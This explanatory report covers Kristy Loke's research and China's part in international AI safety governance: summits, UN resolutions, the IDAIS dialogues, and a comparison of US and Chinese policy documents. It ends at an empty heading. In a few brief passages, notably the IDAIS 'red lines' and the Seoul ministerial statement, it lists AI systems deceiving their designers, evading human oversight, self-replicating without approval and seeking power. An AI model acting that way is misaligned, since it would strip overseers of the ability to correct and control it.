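# Kristy Loke on China's international engagement in AI safety governance

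## Who is Kristy Loke, and what part had China taken in AI diplomacy by the end of 2024?

Kristy Loke is a researcher who studies how China develops and governs artificial intelligence, and whether China and the United States can cooperate on its risks. She has a bachelor's degree in philosophy, politics and economics from the University of Warwick and a master's in international and public affairs from the University of Hong Kong. Before turning to research, she worked in Hong Kong as a corporate finance and risk analyst covering Chinese technology companies, according to her website. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists her as a 2023 winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and an affiliate of The Future Society in Paris and Concordia AI in Beijing, all three of which work on AI governance. More recently she has been a research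 fellow at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. She has published little, mainly *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a paper she wrote with seven co-authors, and essays and commentary from 2025 and 2026. In her own writing she argues that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks. She thinks this leaves the two countries room to coordinate on selected risks while they compete elsewhere.

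That view draws on a short diplomatic record, most of it from between October 2023 and the end of 2024. Much of it concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the large-scale harm such models could do through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Part of the record is official, consisting of meetings between governments and texts they negotiated. The rest is Track II dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet without the authority to commit their governments. A Chinese scientist's signature on a Track II statement is therefore evidence of that scientist's views, and only indirectly of what the Chinese government would accept.

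Loke has commented little on these events. Most of her comments come from a late 2024 interview on the Preparing for AI podcast. Cartwright and Rhodes published the interview in two parts as *CHINA'S AI REVOLUTION*. In the first part, she called US–China cooperation on governance "very top of mind" in her work, but her remarks on particular diplomatic steps are all in the second.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

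President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of overseas investment (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China had the text circulated at the United Nations through the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

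The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is a list of principles. Several would fit in a Western safety document, though others would not. Under these principles, developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Governments should set up testing and assessment based on levels of risk and fight misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Governments, "especially major countries", should also show restraint in military uses.

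The other principles are about who gets to have the technology. Every country, whatever its size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. No country appears by name, but the United States had begun restricting exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier, and it is hard to think of another intended target. China also promises to support discussions, within the UN framework, on an international institution to govern AI. This is support for a conversation: the text contains no mandate, membership or powers for such a body. (The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that dates from July 2026, belongs to a later stage of Chinese policy.)

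The Initiative is not binding on anyone, including China. Its operative part opens with "we would like to suggest". It sets no thresholds or deadlines and does not call for separate rules for the most capable models.

Loke does not appear to have published anything specifically about the Initiative. She mentioned it twice in the interview with Cartwright and Rhodes, once about safety and once about diplomacy. She first cited it as evidence that Chinese AI companies work under a government that "cares about AI controllability". Later, partly paraphrasing a Chinese legal expert, she said that China has taken part in other people's events and now wants its own "name card" in international governance and to shape some of the rules. On this account, China would achieve this partly through good diplomacy, by looking like a responsible developer, and by offering a proposal that other countries find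 attractive. She identified that proposal as "AI for all", the safe distribution of the technology to more people and to developing countries, and contrasted it with export controls that China regards as containment. Her reading fits the Initiative's text well. It also means that the safety language is not, by itself, evidence of concern about frontier risk, since the same sentences serve a campaign for status and access.

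### Bletchley and Seoul

Two weeks after Xi's speech, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China attended and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). This was the clearest statement on frontier risk that the Chinese government had endorsed by the end of 2024. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation.

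The signatories made looser commitments about how to respond. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and support an international research network. Each country would write its own risk-based policies, and the signatories accepted that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing but did not require them to submit to any test.

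The next day, a smaller group discussed government involvement in testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, but not China or any Chinese company. The governments present planned to work with others that had "aligned interests", to share test results where they safely could, and to develop common standards. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute as a first contribution. China had no equivalent until February 2025, when it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied.

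So the split that people usually date to the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was already visible at Bletchley, though Seoul made it more obvious. The Seoul summit produced three intergovernmental documents, which the Australian government reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration and its annex on safety science came from the same ten countries and the European Union that had met on testing at Bletchley. Twenty-seven countries, not including China, backed the third document, a ministerial statement.

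The ministerial statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers described how a model could pose a severe risk, such as by giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating itself without human approval. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the following summit in France. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the statement created no legal obligation.

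It is unclear how much China's absence from the list of signatories means. The UK government's account of the summit's close, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, records that China attended in person, with officials, academics and companies, and joined the ministers' discussions on safety, but it does not explain why China did not sign. Support was not limited to Western countries, since India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia all signed. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had joined at Bletchley, are also missing from the Seoul list (though the European Union signed, which covers Ireland at least), so an absence need not mean an objection to the contents. Still, the Chinese government had not accepted the idea of shared thresholds by the end of the summit.

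Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, was among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's opening day. It was the only Chinese company to sign then, though MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by 2025 (MLex, 2025). The pledges are more substantive than anything the governments signed. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a framework showing how it measures the risks of its frontier models and at what point it would consider a risk intolerable. If safeguards could not keep risks below that point, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due by the French summit of February 2025.

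In the interview, Loke singled out Zhipu's signature as interesting because the company has long tried to match OpenAI's moves. Its chief executive had spoken seriously of replicating OpenAI's "superalignment" team, since dissolved, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Loke also warned that Chinese companies follow Western debates closely, so if leading American firms decide that safety can wait, Chinese firms may do the same. She saw this as a chance for the United States to lead by example.

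The pledges are voluntary, though, and Zhipu's follow-through was poor. Twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, but Zhipu was not one of them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Zhipu among the signatories that had yet to publish, along with the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, France's Mistral and the American company Inflection. The failure to publish is therefore as much a weakness of voluntary pledges in general as a Chinese one. Even so, Zhipu's signature is weaker evidence of engagement than it seemed in 2024, because the deadline has passed and the company has not published a policy.

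### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024, China and the United States each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

The General Assembly adopted the American resolution first, on 21 March. The United States had tabled the draft ten days earlier. China was not among the more than fifty sponsors listed on its first page (UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, 2024), but it joined before adoption. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) counts China among 123 co-sponsors. The American representative told the Assembly that her country had worked with over 120 countries on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

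The resolution is mainly about development, especially access to AI for poorer countries, and contains little on frontier risk. It covers only AI "in the non-military domain". The dangers it lists are mostly wider digital divides, discrimination, and damage to privacy and the integrity of information, with a brief mention of accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". It encourages member states to test systems before deployment and share information on risks.

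The UN General Assembly then adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July. Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack, and the theme comes directly from the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported over 140 co-sponsors in *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). No delegation, including the American one, asked for a vote.

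General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, but these two show that the United States and China could each accept a text the other had led, even in a year of chip controls and poor relations. The subject was sharing AI's benefits, where agreement requires the fewest concessions from both sides.

### IDAIS, the scientists' channel

The most specific statements on frontier risk with Chinese signatories came from outside government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together with governance experts for a few days at a time. Participants then publish a short consensus statement, which they sign as individuals. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China were among the first conveners.

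At Ditchley Park in England, in October 2023, the participants called for coordinated global action on AI risks and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
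- substantially helping people to build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about its ability to cross any of the other lines.

In Venice in September 2024, the group turned to practical measures. It proposed that states prepare jointly for AI emergencies, that developers show their systems are safe before crossing agreed thresholds, and that governments fund independent research into ways of verifying such claims across borders. The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

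The Beijing list and the Seoul ministerial statement, issued two months apart, both treat deception, unapproved self-replication and help with weapons as grave dangers. Prominent Chinese scientists signed the Beijing list, but the Chinese government did not sign the Seoul statement. Optimists can say that these ideas have respected advocates inside China, and sceptics can answer that the advocates had not yet persuaded the government. These documents alone are not enough to settle the disagreement.

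Siddiqui and colleagues give the dialogues considerable weight and discuss them alongside the talks on AI that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, held with Xi in 2023. Saad Siddiqui, the paper's first author, works at the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. The paper describes the dialogues accurately, but he is not a disinterested judge of how much they achieve. Loke did not discuss IDAIS or the UN resolutions in the podcast.

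### The government talks of 2024

The United States and China opened official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The delegations issued no joint statement, and no agreement beyond the decision to meet is on the public record.

The second step had more substance. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments thereby accepted, at the highest level, a limit on what an AI system may do. The limit is narrow, because it covers the decision to launch but not AI in early warning or conventional weapons. It has no treaty behind it and no means of checking compliance, and it required neither side to give up anything it was known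 to want. Siddiqui and colleagues call it an "agreement on preventing AI control over nuclear weapons decisions", which is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean an arms control agreement.

Loke did not comment on the Geneva meeting or the nuclear statement in either part of the interview, but she explained why she thought talks should continue. Chinese models were getting close to the frontier, and their makers seemed to lack mainly computing power. Because China was so capable, she argued, it made sense for the two countries to keep talking and to treat governance as a global problem. She also suggested that they discuss open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. People outside China use Alibaba's models, just as people outside America use Meta's, and she wanted the most capable open-weight models to face rules that a hobbyist's would not. She did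 not propose a way to do this, and said that control is hard once the weights are released. None of the intergovernmental texts of 2023 and 2024 addresses that difficulty, and in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China calls for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms.

The fullest assessment of this record in Loke's published work is the background section of the 2025 paper, which she co-authored. The paper credits Siddiqui and Lujain Ibrahim as its core contributors. Siddiqui and colleagues see "emerging patterns of U.S.-China cooperation" in these events, and cite Bletchley, the American-led UN resolution, Geneva and the nuclear statement as evidence. They take China's absence from the Seoul statement as a sign of "some limitations to this consensus", and treat Zhipu's pledge as continued engagement by the private sector. They also cite the Cold War, when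 Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations while competing over nuclear weapons.

This summary is defensible, though generous. China signed texts that described risks or promised benefits, but was absent when other governments took up testing and thresholds, the part of the work that would constrain developers. That doesn't undermine the paper's modest conclusion that the two sides have shown they can talk, so someone should work out which topics are worth discussing. To find those topics, Siddiqui and colleagues compared what American and Chinese institutions had written for domestic audiences instead of using the diplomatic texts.

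## On which AI risks and rules do American and Chinese documents agree?

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in American and Chinese domestic documents and presented their findings at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Loke is the paper's third author. She is listed second on an earlier policy-paper version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), which makes the same four recommendations.

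The group deliberately left out international declarations such as Bletchley. Negotiators write those texts so that everyone will sign them, which guarantees some agreement, and a government may sign for the sake of its reputation. Domestic rules and company policies are better evidence of what a government or company would want without such negotiations. Leaving out the declarations also means the study has no evidence of what either government would concede to the other.

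### How the group compared the documents

In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 government policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They coded 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, giving each a label from a fixed list so that passages on the same subject could be compared even when their wording differed.

The labels are an adapted version of those in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the full scheme has 77 labels in five groups:

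- features of an AI system that make it risky, such as bias or poor security
- the harms that may result, such as injury or financial loss
- governance strategies, meaning what the document's authors propose to do
- incentives to comply, such as fines and subsidies
- the sectors in which people use the AI.

AGORA's annotators apply a label only if the working provisions of a document state the point or directly imply it. Preambles don't count.

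Siddiqui and colleagues then compared the American and Chinese passages on each topic and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak, based on the substance of the passages and not only on whether both countries had mentioned the topic.

The scheme has an American slant. Its risk labels come from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, its harm labels come from a Georgetown project, and most of the documents in the archive are American. The labels are likely to cover whatever American regulators worry about, but they are less suited to Chinese concerns without an American counterpart, such as the political security of the state. Adapting the labels may only partly fix that.

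### Where the overlap is strong and where it is weak

The group found strong overlap on four topics. Documents from both countries call for transparency towards users and for reliable systems. They also favour bringing companies, researchers and officials together to work on the rules, and using AI itself to improve safety.

American and Chinese documents overlapped moderately on several topics, including dangerous capabilities, evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Overlap was weak on topics including privacy, liability and disclosure.

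American and Chinese documents agree strongly on transparency but weakly on disclosure, which AGORA treats as a separate category. Transparency is a quality that people want a system to have, while disclosure is a way of governing it by making someone hand over information. Liability is similar to disclosure, since it settles who pays when something goes wrong. So the two countries' documents agree most about what good AI looks like and how to discuss it, and less about duties that would burden developers. The diplomatic record to 2024 shows much the same pattern.

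The topics on which the documents only partly agree matter most for frontier risk. These include dangerous capabilities and how to test for them, which are closer to what Loke hopes the two governments can coordinate on than reliability and user transparency are. Reliability and transparency are worthwhile aims for any software, and two countries could agree on both without discussing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

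### Chemical hazards: one subject, two kinds of test

Siddiqui and colleagues use chemical hazards to show how partial the agreement between American and Chinese documents can be. A safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, lists chemical hazards as a type of prohibited content. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), focuses on how much a model would add to someone's ability to make a weapon.

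In a content-based evaluation, testers put questions to a model and check its answers for content that should not be there. In a capability-based evaluation, testers try to find out what a person could do with the model but not without it.

A model can pass a content test and fail a capability test, or the reverse. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents passes on content, but it fails on capability if, with its refusals removed, it could guide an amateur through the difficult steps of making one. A model that repeats a few facts about toxicity found in any encyclopedia might fail a strict content test, although it brings nobody closer to a weapon.

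Biden's order focuses on capability. It covers, among others, models that could perform well at "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities, so the definition disregards what a content test measures. The difference matters for open-weight models because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards, a danger the order also mentions.

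Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons. Developers of models that met the definition had to report their safety tests to the government. Until officials settled the technical criteria, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Even here chemistry got less attention than biology, since the interim list of test results that companies had to report mentions biological weapons but not chemical ones.

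The countries do differ, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. In *Abandoned?*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, one of the paper's authors, recalled that the first version of the CAICT benchmark, from April 2024, also tested for "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". Those categories concern a model's tendencies more than forbidden subjects. Ding thought the benchmark had since shrunk, because the update for early 2025 covered only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up.

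He later withdrew that judgement. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he says he had missed CAICT's safety tests of coding models. In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu: two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, which limits what people abroad can learn from them.

Other Chinese institutions have moved closer to the capability approach. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, one of Loke's former affiliations, published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step but judges Chinese work on evaluation far less developed than American and British work. The Chinese government has also taken up the chemical question.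 Its white paper on arms control described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The government had earlier co-hosted a workshop on the subject with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. On this example, at least, China has narrowed the gap that Siddiqui and colleagues found in 2024.

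### Four recommendations, and who should act on them

Siddiqui and colleagues first recommend that the two governments strengthen their official dialogue on national security, including how to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from spreading to non-state groups. This is the most important of the four recommendations for frontier risk, even though the documents overlapped only moderately on these topics. The group evidently did not limit itself to the topics with the most overlap, and it was right not to, since a dialogue confined to reliability would miss most of the danger.

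Later opinion gives the proposal some support. In 2026 the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, asked 13 people to rate twelve topics for government talks, some of them taken from this study. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked in Track II dialogue or AI safety. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to close security holes in open-source software a better than even chance of productive talks. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, however, the leading topics included chemical, biological and similar threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors, which is close to the first recommendation. The sample is tiny and drawn from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so the ratings amount to little more than 13 informed opinions. A Chinese essay published by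 Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, similarly calls misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation".

Governments and companies would share the second task, which is to explore common technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. They could do this in existing bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, or in new ones. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, also chairs a new AI safety group in China's main cybersecurity standards committee. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for work towards international mutual recognition of evaluation results, as AI Safety in China reported. But as the chemical example shows, an American certificate about capability and a Chinese one about content would cover different things, so neither side could sensibly accept the other's in place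 of its own.

International industry consortia would take up the third, on content provenance, or tracing where a picture, recording or text came from and whether AI made it. They could admit Chinese companies to their existing discussions or set up separate ones with them. Neither government would need to reveal anything about its most advanced models, so this is probably the easiest of the four to begin and the least relevant to loss of control.

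The fourth recommendation is to hold Track II dialogues, where experts would discuss new approaches to safety and governance before either government has settled on a position.

The group set aside subjects it judged too sensitive or too closely tied to existing tensions. The four recommendations are therefore starting points, chosen partly because they looked feasible. The study provides no evidence on how talks about the hardest subjects would go.

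### How much weight the results can bear

Content analysts often have two people code the same passages separately and then calculate how often they agree, allowing for chance. Siddiqui and colleagues used no formal measure of this kind. AGORA's managers have a second annotator review every document, and they still warn of inconsistent labelling. Without a figure for agreement, a reader cannot tell whether another team would have drawn the line between moderate and weak overlap in the same place. Findings at the extremes are safer, because it would take a lot of miscoding to show strong overlap on reliability where none existed.

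The make-up of the sample is a more serious weakness. Of the 189 American passages, 161 (85 per cent) come from executive branch documents, notably Biden's 2023 order, while nearly half of the Chinese passages come from companies. The study therefore largely compares the Biden administration with a mixture of Chinese officials and firms. A match between a Chinese company's policy and the White House's does not show that the two governments agree. Some of the similarity may also come from imitation, since Loke said in her 2024 podcast interview that Chinese companies follow Western debates closely.

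A larger sample would be easier to assemble now. AGORA alone held over 1,000 documents by April 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). But a larger sample would still be imbalanced as long as the archive leans towards American texts.

Similar wording can hide differences in practice. Developers must complete a filing process before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* compares this process, which includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, to licensing. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined the standards that took effect in November 2025 and concluded that in official Chinese usage, AI safety "puts political security first". Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that had signed safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to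 those standards. An American reader could easily take those companies' promises of "safety" to mean something else. Kimmel warns that a diplomatic agreement carries little weight if the parties define its terms differently.

Siddiqui and colleagues can accept much of this. They describe their search for common ground as "one specific angle" on the choice of topics, and their own chemical example shows the risk of reading too much into a shared heading. They claim only that these subjects are promising ones to talk about. Differences in meaning matter less for such talks than for a treaty, since a first meeting is largely for finding out what the other side means. I think that reply works for the moderate topics, where the differences are specific enough to put on an agenda. It works less well for the strong ones, because general agreement that AI should be reliable gives negotiators little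 to work on.

### The documents that have come since

The American half of the evidence soon became outdated. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day the policy-paper version came out. His later orders have had other priorities. In December 2025 he described the purpose of *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) in terms of American leadership, security and "dominance across many domains".

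Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, comes closest to a replacement on frontier models. Developers may volunteer new models for a government review of up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and officials use a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it counts as a frontier model. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but it describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

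The sample also included the voluntary commitments that American companies made in 2023. Six companies signed a successor to these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

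Chinese policy has changed more by adding new texts. Besides the standards of November 2025, the main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies released in September 2025. According to Singer and colleagues, it pairs each type of risk with technical countermeasures and calls for a national system of AI safety assessment. The risks it covers include loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework is a reference text and not a law, though Singer and colleagues think future policy may build on it.

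Chinese authorities now write about weapons risks more explicitly than they did in 2024, while the current American order classifies models by their cyber capabilities. Anyone who repeated the study today might find more overlap on cyber risks and evaluations, but could no longer use Biden's order as the American position on chemical weapons.

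## Is China racing to AGI, and why does Loke think the answer matters?

Governments that state the same concerns about AI may still not cooperate if one believes the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Many American technologists and policymakers believe this about China and AGI. Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, dispute it in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay published in The Wire China, a news site about Chinese business, on 14 September 2025.

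### The essay's argument

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke first argue that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They give four reasons:

1. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near. They see current methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough.
2. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target, and it is unclear whether they want it.
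3. Chinese policy favours diffusion, the spread of AI use through the economy. The government promotes adoption through its AI+ Initiative and tries to give large and small companies more computing power and data.
4. There is no sign of major state investment in an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb.

They conclude that the race is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". These companies invoke China when they ask for new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and freedom from state regulation. Talk of a contest with one winner makes international cooperation less likely. China is taking "meaningful steps on governance and safety" and wants to cooperate on risks, so the United States is wasting an opportunity.

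The story has affected policy as well as lobbying. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke link it to the Biden administration's chip controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also traces those controls partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

Some of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's four premises are better supported than others. They name none of the doubting advisers. However, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also reports a growing view among leading Chinese technologists, officials and researchers that large language models are not the best path. It calls this view "self-serving", presumably because a country short of advanced chips has reason to play down a method that needs many of them.

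The premise about diffusion has the best evidence. The government announced AI+ in its 2024 work report, and the Communist Party later called for advancing it "across the board" in its recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan (Xinhua 2025). Officials also aim for the deep use of three to five general-purpose models in factories, plus specialised models for every industrial sector, according to manufacturing guidance translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They could meet these goals for using AI without a breakthrough in what models can do.

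The policy has also lasted. On 3 November 2026, China's planning commission said it would deepen and widen AI+ through 2030, according to *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026), a report in the Japanese edition of People's Daily.

### Loke on the Politburo's study session

Loke had made part of this case alone earlier in 2025. In April, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the Communist Party. DigiChina's *Forum* published short commentaries on the official account of the session, including one by Loke.

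Loke thought Xi was still committed to the "new whole-of-nation" approach. In her account, the government supplies organisation and resources but accepts that the market delivers the breakthroughs, a less centralised arrangement than the phrase suggests. She concluded that the state would keep playing a "pivotal but measured role" even after the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had startled investors that winter.

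Second, Loke connected the session's emphasis on applications with the Four Orientations, Xi's 2020 guidance for science, which she took to mean that economic transformation and value creation should set the priorities. In her view, China believes it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption. That would explain why, after ChatGPT, the government worked on market reform and access to computing power instead of putting key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions".

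The Four Orientations direct scientists towards the world's scientific frontier, the economy, the nation's major needs, and people's lives and health. An official who wanted to fund AGI research could cite the first of these. Helen Toner of CSET offered better support for Loke when she noticed that the official account mentioned neither AGI nor large language models. Zheng Nanning, the expert chosen to address the leaders, specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner cautioned that this was only a brief glimpse of the party's thinking.

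Finally, Loke read Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" as a growing commitment to help developing countries acquire the technology and the know-how to govern it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced the phrase to statements such as the one IDAIS issued in Venice, and took it as a sign that international ideas about safety were reaching China's leaders. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Xi called AI's risks "unprecedented" but did not specify any. Loke's reading is more cautious than Singer's and offers less support for cooperation on frontier risk.

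She also planned a public talk on how China views AGI, covering why it sees AI development differently from Silicon Valley and how much room that leaves for global coordination.

### Is China willing to cooperate?

China might not want to cooperate even if it is not racing. As evidence that it might, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to work on a national AI law and a 2024 party resolution that proposed a system for overseeing AI security. Their main institutional evidence is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

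*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s. When Britain and the United States announced safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Several publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

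The result was a coalition, which spared the government from choosing a winner. It was launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Lab. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao of IDAIS and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice.

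CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members test models, but the association does not. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. An official from the planning commission has confirmed that the government backs it, though the exact relationship is unclear.

CnAISDA's founding document proposes early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". That is notable because China had not signed the Seoul statement on thresholds nine months earlier. But a loosely organised association can endorse an idea without committing the state to it. At the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Chinese companies renewed their safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more attention to frontier risks. DeepSeek, which had signed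 the first version, was absent.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference on 26 July, three days after the Trump administration released its own plan for "Winning the AI Race", according to NTU's *US-China's tussle over AI standards is a battle for trust* (2025). Li also backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke quote the plan's appeal for "global solidarity" to make AI safe, reliable, controllable and fair, and mention its support for global technical standards. AI Frontiers reads the plan as a rival vision to the American one, centred on collaboration and on spreading AI capacity widely. It concludes that frontier safety comes second to development and growth in China's policy at home and abroad.

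Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concede several obstacles:

- The international network of AI safety institutes does not include Chinese institutions.
- The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations on security grounds.
- American officials object to political censorship in Chinese models and to Chinese influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.
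- Some American experts say that export controls have made it harder to work with China on governance.

The Entity List is an especially awkward obstacle because the academy, which is on the list, belongs to CnAISDA. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage exchanges, because it is unclear what contact is allowed on a subject as technical as AI.

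All this is good evidence that influential Chinese experts want to cooperate, but weaker evidence that the government does. Singer and colleagues attribute the government's support for CnAISDA mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim of a "strong appetite for cooperation on risks" goes somewhat further than CnAISDA's record supports.

### Do Chinese leaders want AGI?

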